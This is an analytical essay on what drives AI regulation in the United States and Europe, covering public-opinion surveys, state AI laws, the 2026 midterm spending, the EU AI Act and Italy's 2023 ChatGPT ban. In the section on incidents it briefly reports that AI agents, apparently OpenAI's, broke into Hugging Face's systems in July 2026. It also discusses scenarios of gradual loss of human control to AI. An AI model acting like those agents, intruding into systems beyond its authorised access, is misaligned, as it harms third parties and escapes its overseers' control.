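Public preferences cannot explain why the United States and Germany regulate AI differently, because they hardly differ between the two countries. Americans and Germans are among the people who most want safety to come first, yet Germany is subject to the EU's AI Act and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the EU's approach the closest to what people want. They find the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

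Public opinion could still be necessary for regulation even if it doesn't explain why laws differ. Public unease may be why so many governments regulate AI at all, while other factors determine how strictly they do it. The survey also doesn't measure how much people care about the issue. Someone who must choose between two proposals may pick the safer one but vote based on the price of groceries. If Germans cared more than Americans did, similar preferences could lead to different laws.

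The direction of public preferences is a bigger problem for the culture-first argument. In Sahoo's chain, culture pushes politics towards regulation that speeds up AI adoption. If American rules are looser than Americans want, something other than public opinion keeps them loose. A defender could reply that lawmakers' culture is what matters, or that people who use AI every day stop caring about rules they still endorse in surveys. Either reply might be right, but a general poll about regulation supports neither.

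Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects. AI capability may therefore again be a common cause of changes in opinion and law.

### What predicts state AI laws

Comparing American states avoids many of the differences between countries, and the states provide many bills to study. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

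Counts like these are a poor measure of how much regulation there is, because a legislature that announces three studies can have a higher count than one that passes a single strict law. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 that were clearly about AI, and used a language model, with human checks, to sort them by what they would do. They classified 61.7% as regulatory and one in four as procedural, meaning that the bill would only have set up a task force, a study or a report. The remaining 13% or so promoted AI.

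Few AI bills become law, and few of those laws bind companies. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific duties on the companies that develop or use AI. Many of the others dealt with deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people) or funded AI research and training.

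Hayden concludes that these laws show what Americans want, including transparency, safety and accountability. That assumes legislators respond to public opinion, which is the point in question. The laws would look the same if legislators had followed lobbyists, copied each other or acted on their own convictions. Hayden may be right about public opinion, since his list resembles what people tell pollsters, but he needs polls to show it.

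Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, statistically tested possible causes of state AI laws. By August 2022, when their study period ended, states had considered 181 AI bills and enacted 27, so the results describe AI politics before ChatGPT. In their main model, each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state was associated with about 65% lower odds of adopting an AI law.

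Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators in hard times avoid a technology that voters associate with job losses, but they did not measure what voters thought about AI. Some of their other results also fit this explanation poorly. In several models, legislators in states with high unemployment were more likely to support AI bills that reached a final vote.

Higher inflation was also associated with fewer AI laws, but this result deserves less weight because Parinandi and colleagues used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The national rate cannot explain why one state acted and another did not, and over so few years its effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed.

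The evidence on party control is suggestive but imprecise. When Democrats controlled a state's whole government, the odds of adoption were about nine times higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to about a hundred times higher. The difference between the parties is clearer in individual legislators' votes. On bills to protect consumers from AI, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. On other AI bills, which mostly promoted the industry, Parinandi and colleagues found no clear difference between the parties.

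*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a Brookings Institution analysis by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), also found a role for party. It examined 385 bills to identify combinations of conditions associated with high or low legislative activity. States introduced many AI bills if they leaned Democratic and had young populations, or if they had high incomes and a Democratic governor. Activity was low in Republican-leaning states and in states with older populations that had either low incomes or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both political will and money to act.

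Their result on age does not fit a simple model in which legislatures follow public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found that older people want AI regulated more than younger people do, so under that model, states with older populations should be more active. Instead, they tend to be less active. This evidence is not decisive, because the inactive states with older populations also tend to be poor or Republican, and the opinion data come from seven countries. Still, it suggests that money and party control can outweigh public opinion.

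| Study | What it covers | What goes with more AI legislation | Measure of opinion on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | Bills and laws up to 2022 | Low unemployment, a large economy, possibly Democratic control | None; Trump's vote share is a rough stand-in |
| Denford and colleagues | 385 bills | Democratic voters or governors, youth, high income | None |
| Langehennig and Roney | 3,124 bills, sorted by purpose | Not tested | None |
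| Hayden | 276 enacted laws | Not tested | None; infers opinion from the laws |

None of these studies measures opinion on AI. Parinandi and colleagues included Donald Trump's share of the vote partly because it might reflect hostility to AI among people who had lost out economically. States where he did well introduced fewer AI bills but were not clearly less likely to adopt AI laws. But his vote share also reflects views on immigration, abortion and much else. The studies provide some evidence that politics affects AI regulation, but they don't test whether opinion affects politics. Testing that would take polls on AI in every state, repeated over years, like the data that Caughey and Warshaw assembled for liberalism in general.

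States also copy each other, which weakens the link between a state's laws and its own residents' opinions. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, on condition that the legislature later make it nearly identical to California's. Illinois then modelled its law on both. This copying may be new, because Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states followed their neighbours or politically similar states in the years up to 2022, when there were few AI laws to copy.

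### How AI becomes a party issue

Parties can shape public opinion as well as follow it. Most people have never read an AI bill, so a voter who hears her governor attack one as a threat to jobs, or defend it as protection for children, may adopt the governor's view. Political scientists call such statements elite cues. If elite cues are strong, opinion and law will match because politicians influenced both, and a poll taken after a law passes will show more support than there was beforehand.

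Politicians had unusual freedom on AI at first because neither party had a settled position on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. Of the 129 legislators who replied, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and the parties did not differ significantly. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the sample may lean towards legislators already interested in AI.

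The parties disagreed once the questions became specific. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. When asked about police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI becomes partisan when legislators connect it to something the parties already fight about, such as race, policing or the size of government.

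An Idaho bill shows how a sponsor can avoid this. In 2019 the state's legislature debated a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that such software was free of bias, but opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and stressed transparency instead. The amended bill, which opened the software to public inspection, passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill, so public worry was not the only force behind it.

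In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. But two years later, a group of Republicans voted against a proposal that some of these employers also report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over discrimination by insurers' algorithms, yet some of the same Republicans supported limits on facial recognition a year later.

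These cases show that the same unease about AI can produce a unanimous vote or a party-line one, depending on how a few legislators and lobbyists present the problem. The culture-first argument leaves out this step. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed those that party conflict blocked. Their work shows how party positions on AI form, but not whether the public adopts them, because they did not survey voters.

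Jacobson and colleagues expect cooperation to become harder as the parties settle on positions. Consistent with this, Parinandi and colleagues found that by 2022 legislators divided by party more on AI than on the average bill. But some recent votes do not fit the trend. In 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to undergo annual independent audits. Only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

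The bill's mandatory audit did not divide the parties, although a rule that strict would be expected to. This may be because the bill dealt with catastrophes such as chemical weapons and large cyber-attacks rather than with bias. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would regulate, may also have helped, since Republican legislators in the earlier survey considered private companies much more important to listen to than Democrats did.

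### Incidents and the laws around them

An incident involving AI can also be a common cause, because it can frighten the public and persuade legislators separately. For example, in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Two large states signed AI safety laws within about two months of the attack, one before it and one after.

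| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Senator Jerry McNerney introduces SB 813 in California |
| 27 January 2026 | The California Senate passes SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 |
| 27 May 2026 | The Illinois House passes SB 315, and the governor says he will sign it |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 11–13 July 2026 | AI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
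| 20 July 2026 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 August 2026 | The California Legislature gives SB 813 final approval |
| 9 September 2026 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 813 |

The attack cannot have caused the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed five days before it began. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported in May that he had already committed himself. But the dates rule out only this incident. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI. He also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. Legislators can also act because they expect an incident. The Illinois law requires companies to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, which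 suggests that legislators there expected some.

The attack may have influenced California's SB 813, but the order of events does not show that it did. The bill sets up a system for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models. FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate had passed it almost six months before the attack. The plan for independent assessors was already in the bill's title by then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, already noted growing support for independent evaluation from industry, federal policymakers and other states. The attack could have influenced only the final amendments, the last votes and Newsom's signature.

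Sen. Jerry McNerney linked the law to current events in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, saying that "just this week" people had learned of real threats to humanity from AI systems and agents. He did not name an incident, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack almost eight weeks earlier. He also had an incentive to make a bill from early 2025 sound urgent. In the same statement, he said that the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's own expert panel, which gave Newsom a reason to sign it regardless of what happened in July.

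How much the signature reveals depends on how likely it was anyway. Let p₀ be the chance that Newsom would have signed SB 813 without the attack, and p₁ the chance with it. If the attack could only have made him more willing, the probability that his signature depended on it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose that the attack raised the bill's chance of becoming law to 95%. If the chance was already 90%, the probability that the bill became law because of the attack is about 5%. If the chance was only 30%, that probability is about 68%. These numbers are invented, but the Senate vote and the panel's recommendation suggest that the bill had good prospects before July. Opposition from technology trade associations suggests that its prospects were weaker, because Newsom might have listened to them if the attack hadn't happened.

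The two laws also differ in strictness, and Illinois passed the stricter one even though it acted before the attack and California acted after it. Illinois made audits compulsory, while McNerney's office describes California's framework as voluntary. California's law creates rules for the organisations that carry out assessments but, on this description, does not require AI companies to use those organisations, so it is only partly regulation in the sense used here. A single pair of laws proves little, especially as California already had a binding law on the most powerful models. Still, a frightening event does not automatically lead to a strict law, even when the legislature is in session and a suitable bill is pending.

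The attack could still affect regulation in Illinois. The audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so legislators have time to strengthen or weaken them. A study that recorded only the date of signing would miss any such change.

Researchers could better estimate how incidents affect AI legislation by comparing states whose legislatures were in session when an incident became public with states whose legislatures had adjourned. Many state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, while California's runs until the end of August. Legislatures set these calendars long in advance, for reasons unrelated to AI incidents. But states with long sessions tend to be large and to have full-time legislators, so a fair test would need several incidents at different times of year and would compare each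 state's response to incidents during its sessions with its response to incidents outside them.

Even this design would estimate only the total effect of an incident on legislation. To learn whether the effect passes through public opinion, researchers would also need polls from the same states just before and just after each incident. If legislators introduced bills within days and opinion moved only weeks later, the change in opinion could not have caused the bills. If opinion moved first, it might have caused them, but legislators may also have been responding to the incident itself and needed time to draft the bills.

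## The argument that companies and states come first

If public opinion does not explain why American AI rules are so loose, the obvious alternative causes are the companies that sell AI and the governments that fear falling behind their rivals. Some writers think the loss of human control starts with companies or governments, and that cultural change mostly follows.

The economy-first argument has four premises:

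1. Competition forces firms to adopt AI and hand it decisions.
2. Adoption moves income and power from workers to those firms.
3. The firms use their power to shape law and public opinion.
4. Friendlier law and opinion let them replace more people, and the sequence repeats.

Kulveit and colleagues sketch this sequence in their executive summary as an example of how trouble in one system spreads to the others. They give four reasons to expect the first step. A firm that keeps people in charge of investment or supply decisions will fall behind a rival that lets faster AI systems decide. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe taxes and must obey labour laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Firms and individuals also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace,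 which makes the replacement more likely.

The last of these reasons depends on a shared belief, so even the economy-first argument includes a step where culture comes first. If students avoid translation courses because everyone says machines will do the work, that expectation has changed the economy before the machines have.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended the sequence in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The order of events fits his case, since cotton had made Manchester rich decades before the Reform Act of 1832 gave it seats in Parliament. However, the aristocrats lost ground to other humans. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive account of how the human owners of a machine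 economy would lose their share of it, and he calls himself an amateur in history and economics.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes this objection. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the AI systems. Competition gives them no reason to let the systems own themselves, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. On this view, the second premise leads to a small group of very powerful humans, not to the loss of human control. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power while AI systems do what their owners want.

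### Whether competition forces firms to hand over decisions

A simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, shows when the first premise holds. Suppose two firms each choose between keeping people in charge and handing decisions to AI. In this invented example, each firm earns 10 a year if both keep people in charge and 8 if both hand over decisions. If only one hands them over, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. In any single year, each firm earns more by handing over decisions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore do so, and each earns 8 instead of 10.

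The result can change if the firms compete every year, because each can threaten to hand over for good as soon as the other does. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping people in charge is worth 10 / (1 − δ), while breaking ranks is worth 14 + 8δ / (1 − δ). Restraint pays if

δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 8) = 2/3.

A profitable company that expects to be in business for decades easily meets this condition, but a start-up with six months of cash may not. The threat also works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and countries. They deal with each other repeatedly, truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger, and governments can impose the same rule on every company. To make the opposing case as strong as possible,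 the author uses a scenario with around twenty leading developers and hundreds of firms selling products built on their models, where restraint would be harder.

### What keeps culture in check

The same notes accept that cultures have so far stayed within a limit that keeps people economically productive, because societies whose customs left people unable to work lost out to others. This limit is stricter than the need to keep people alive, since it also works against customs that leave people healthy but unproductive. It disappears only when AI can do the work, so the economic change comes before the worst cultural change.

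If most young adults in a town talked to companion chatbots until four in the morning, the hospital would soon struggle to fill its day shift. Employers and officials would then have a reason to act, whether or not they cared about the young people themselves. They would no longer have that reason once AI ran the hospital.

The limit may remain even then. If people still own most of the wealth, they decide which products sell, including films, companions and ideas. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The author expects strongly anti-human cultures mainly if people have already lost their wealth and legal protections.

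A defender of the culture-first argument can reply that the limit has always been loose. Even according to the notes, products such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses, and people can be lonelier or worse informed without becoming worse at their jobs. Employers' need for workers did not prevent weaker literacy and civic interest among Italians who grew up with Mediaset. The defender can also reply that competition rewards only what customers accept. When British shoppers turned against genetically modified food, competition pushed supermarkets to remove it, so the direction of competitive pressure depended on culture.

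The first reply shows that cultural harm can begin early, but only for harm mild enough to leave people employable. The second reply works better for companies that sell to the public than for those that sell to other companies. Shoppers who would boycott an AI-written children's book will probably never learn which software scheduled its delivery.

### Rivalry between states

The state-first argument applies the same logic to governments. No higher authority protects countries from each other, so each adopts whatever makes it richer and stronger, and its institutions and culture adjust. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) calls this military-economic adaptationism. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, extends the idea to the internal structure of states.

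Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because schooling ordinary people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. He expects that advantage to vanish when AI can do the producing and the fighting. He also expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation, whichever party wins. He adds that voters may not get a say on the most important choices, since nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

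The comparison with oil states adds a fiscal reason, since a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. But an AI company can threaten to expand in another country, whereas oil reserves cannot be moved. A government that relied on AI taxes would therefore depend on a few companies, and power might pass to them even if the state had changed first. In the United States, most federal revenue still comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages, so AI taxes have hardly begun to have this effect there.

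American policy towards China helps to separate the influence of rivalry from that of companies. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), President Trump wrote of a race with adversaries and concluded that American AI companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation. That same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped.

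A government that put rivalry first would hesitate to sell its main rival chips that could help it catch up. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so the decision to allow them could have had a strategic motive. But a company with a great deal to gain had lobbied for it. By November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported new limits on chip exports, which suggests that rivalry has some independent influence on policy.

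### Short-sighted institutions

Sahoo himself proposed a different starting point in March 2026. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, he imagines governments that rely on AI systems with general, human-level abilities. These systems select news for the attention it attracts, so visible crises crowd out slowly developing problems. Officials move money and analysts to each new emergency, and specialists in prevention leave. Human deliberation then seems too slow, institutions hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody has the expertise to object.

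In his simulation, human capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, not on observations of governments.

Three months later, in *Memetic Capture*, he named culture as the entry point. Both claims could be true, because a process can start in one place and do most of its damage by another route. The causal chain in his March paper even begins with a change in media, which counts as culture here. But he also wrote in March that his mechanisms operate in the economy, politics and culture at the same time, which would mean there is no single entry point. The March paper mentions companies too, because one way damage spreads is through economic power, which funds campaigns and controls media platforms. Neither paper offers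 evidence for choosing between these starting points.

### Three cases

Real disputes over AI law provide a rough test. Nobody published the predictions below in advance, so a match with the outcome is weaker evidence. The last column assumes only that law follows public attitudes, whichever way they move. This is more generous to the culture-first argument than Sahoo's own chain, in which attitudes and law both become friendlier to AI.

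| Case | If companies lead | If states lead | If culture leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Congress passes the ban that large companies want | Washington overrides the states to win the race with China | A wary public keeps state laws in place |
| Campaign money in 2026 | Candidates with industry money win and loosen the rules | Results hardly matter, because every party faces the same rivalry | Candidates who share the public's mood win despite the money |
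| EU AI Act | Companies weaken or delay it | Europe loosens it for fear of falling behind | It follows a change in attitudes and loosens only after another |

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). Large technology companies had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

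Senators had reasons besides public opinion for striking the AI moratorium, so their vote does not clearly show that public opinion defeated money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and worried about internet grants. The bill would have made states choose between enforcing AI laws and receiving money from a $42 billion broadband programme, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

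Republican states also had laws to defend. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, a critique of the ban's supporters, Winters and Weiland (2025) counted 1,065 AI bills active in the states in 2025, of which 219 became law. States that Trump had won passed 62% of these laws. They enacted 30% of their bills, compared with 13% in other states. Many of these laws do little, but a governor who has just signed one has a reason to protect it.

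The margin also makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the ban, had negotiated a milder version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz said the milder version could have "passed easily" if she had not. He had an interest in saying so, but once the compromise collapsed, senators also had little to gain from voting for a provision that was bound to fail.

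Republicans revived the idea in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to attach it to a defence bill. Trump's December order then created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. It also called for a federal law that would override the states but spare their rules on child safety and most rules on data centres. These are two of the AI issues that anger voters most, so even an order that presented AI as a race to win made concessions to public opinion.

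The threat of federal action and heavily funded election challengers at first seemed able to freeze state legislation in late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Colorado is the clearest case of retreat. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's law on discriminatory algorithms, and the Justice Department joined the suit. On 14 May the governor signed a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains.

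The economy-first argument can explain part of this result. But the old law had drawn criticism since its passage, even from some consumer advocates, and legislators had already postponed it once. The replacement also reflected recommendations from a group the governor had convened the previous autumn. The state had not lost in court, either. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported that both sides had asked for the pause in enforcement.

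Other states went ahead, including Connecticut, whose governor signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Congress, a bipartisan draft reported in June would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, changed course after her party won the midterm elections. Her new outline would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law when Keith described the dispute on 2 December (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

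Companies that had the president's support failed to obtain a federal ban in well over a year of trying, which counts against the simplest versions of both the economy-first and the state-first arguments. Their failure is weaker evidence for the influence of culture, because state officials tend to defend their own powers whatever the subject. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties again asked Congress to preserve states' authority in November 2026, but they might have done so even if voters had liked AI.

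### Company money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs spent money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, favours light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, favours stricter ones. Some companies evidently see an advantage in regulation, contrary to the economy-first argument's assumption that companies push for looser law. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors, which it denies.

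NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent over $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 41 winners would have won anyway, its money changed one result.

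Both networks mostly avoided races that would have pitted money directly against public opinion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had been bolder in the primaries, especially in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, ran for Congress. Bores lost, and many people credited the industry's money, although Leading the Future spent less against him ($8 million) than Public First spent for him ($15 million).

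Results from competitive races look worse for the industry. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that super PACs funded by cryptocurrency and AI companies backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money probably came from crypto. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the crypto industry spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race in Ohio.

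The clearest defeat for AI money came in South Carolina, where a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the super PAC's spending at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit puts it at just over $4.1 million. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Public opinion had turned against the industry by then. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

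But Graham might well have lost without any dispute over AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned group with no special focus on AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could compare how votes shifted in counties where companies had proposed data centres and in similar counties where they had not.

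The behaviour of legislators is better evidence that opinion affected politics. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, abandoned a broad AI and child-safety bill under pressure from industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and plans to revive the bill. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group, told Politico that lawmakers became more interested in AI rules as the polls grew more negative. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds. He won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose.

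Many OpenAI employees also objected to Leading the Future's part in the Bores race, and Brockman, the company's president, then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to the group. The employees' views limited his political spending, which is the reverse of the third premise.

The industry can still get some of what it wants without winning elections. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so a strict federal law would need at least four Republicans. The 60-vote requirement may explain why companies have avoided strict federal rules but failed to stop state ones, since a federal law overriding the states would need 60 votes too.

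### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few Europeans had had a long conversation with a chatbot by then, so cultural change caused by chatbots cannot explain the proposal, though older attitudes might. Europe already had strict rules on personal data, and the Commission based much of its method on product-safety law, which requires the makers of lifts and toys to show that their products are safe before selling them. The Commission also had a commercial motive, since a single law would spare companies from dealing with 27 national ones. The 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms was likewise a cautious law that came before most people had opinions about the technology.

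ChatGPT then influenced the text. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the large models behind chatbots. But the popularity of chatbots was not the only cause. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the member governments had already agreed on a version that covered general-purpose AI, so officials must have drafted those provisions before ChatGPT came out.

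Companies and national rivalry mattered more at the next stage. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these large models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and did not want to handicap them against American competitors. The final law still kept binding duties.

The Act came into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed to delay those duties by up to sixteen months, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026.

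Public attitudes do not explain this delay. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people a month after the Commission's proposal, and Germans were among those who most wanted safety to come before innovation. Pressure from companies and fear of falling behind the United States and China are better explanations, but they are hard to separate because companies and governments both argued that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness.

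Late technical standards may also explain why the high-risk duties were delayed. Companies need these standards in order to comply, and their lateness has more to do with slow institutions than with lobbying or rivalry. If late standards were the main cause, the duties should take effect once the standards are ready. If competition was the main cause, companies and governments will probably ask for another delay as the new deadline of December 2027 approaches.

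## Whether regulation changes adoption, and adoption changes attitudes

Sahoo's loop also requires that looser rules lead people and firms to adopt AI faster, and that wider use makes people more accepting of it. A regulator's order in 2023 left Italy without ChatGPT for four weeks, which provides an unusually good natural experiment on the effect of regulation on adoption.

### Italy without ChatGPT

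In March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and on 31 March OpenAI cut off Italian internet addresses. Service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and let users object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that no press report had predicted the ban and that the regulator acted over privacy, not the economic effects of AI. The timing of the ban was therefore unrelated to how much Italians gained from the chatbot.

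Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. They took the developers' public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and calculated

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before).

The second bracket removes whatever affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

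In the first two working days after the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Their chance of publishing one on any given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual level of around 2.4%. The effect was gone over the next three working days. Even the two-day drop is uncertain, because Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity in two groups of developers, and only this one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

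The evidence that Italians evaded the ban is stronger. Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and then faded. The number of people using Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers probably lost two days finding a way around the ban.

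Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which no longer supports the headline result. It covers over 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian developers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

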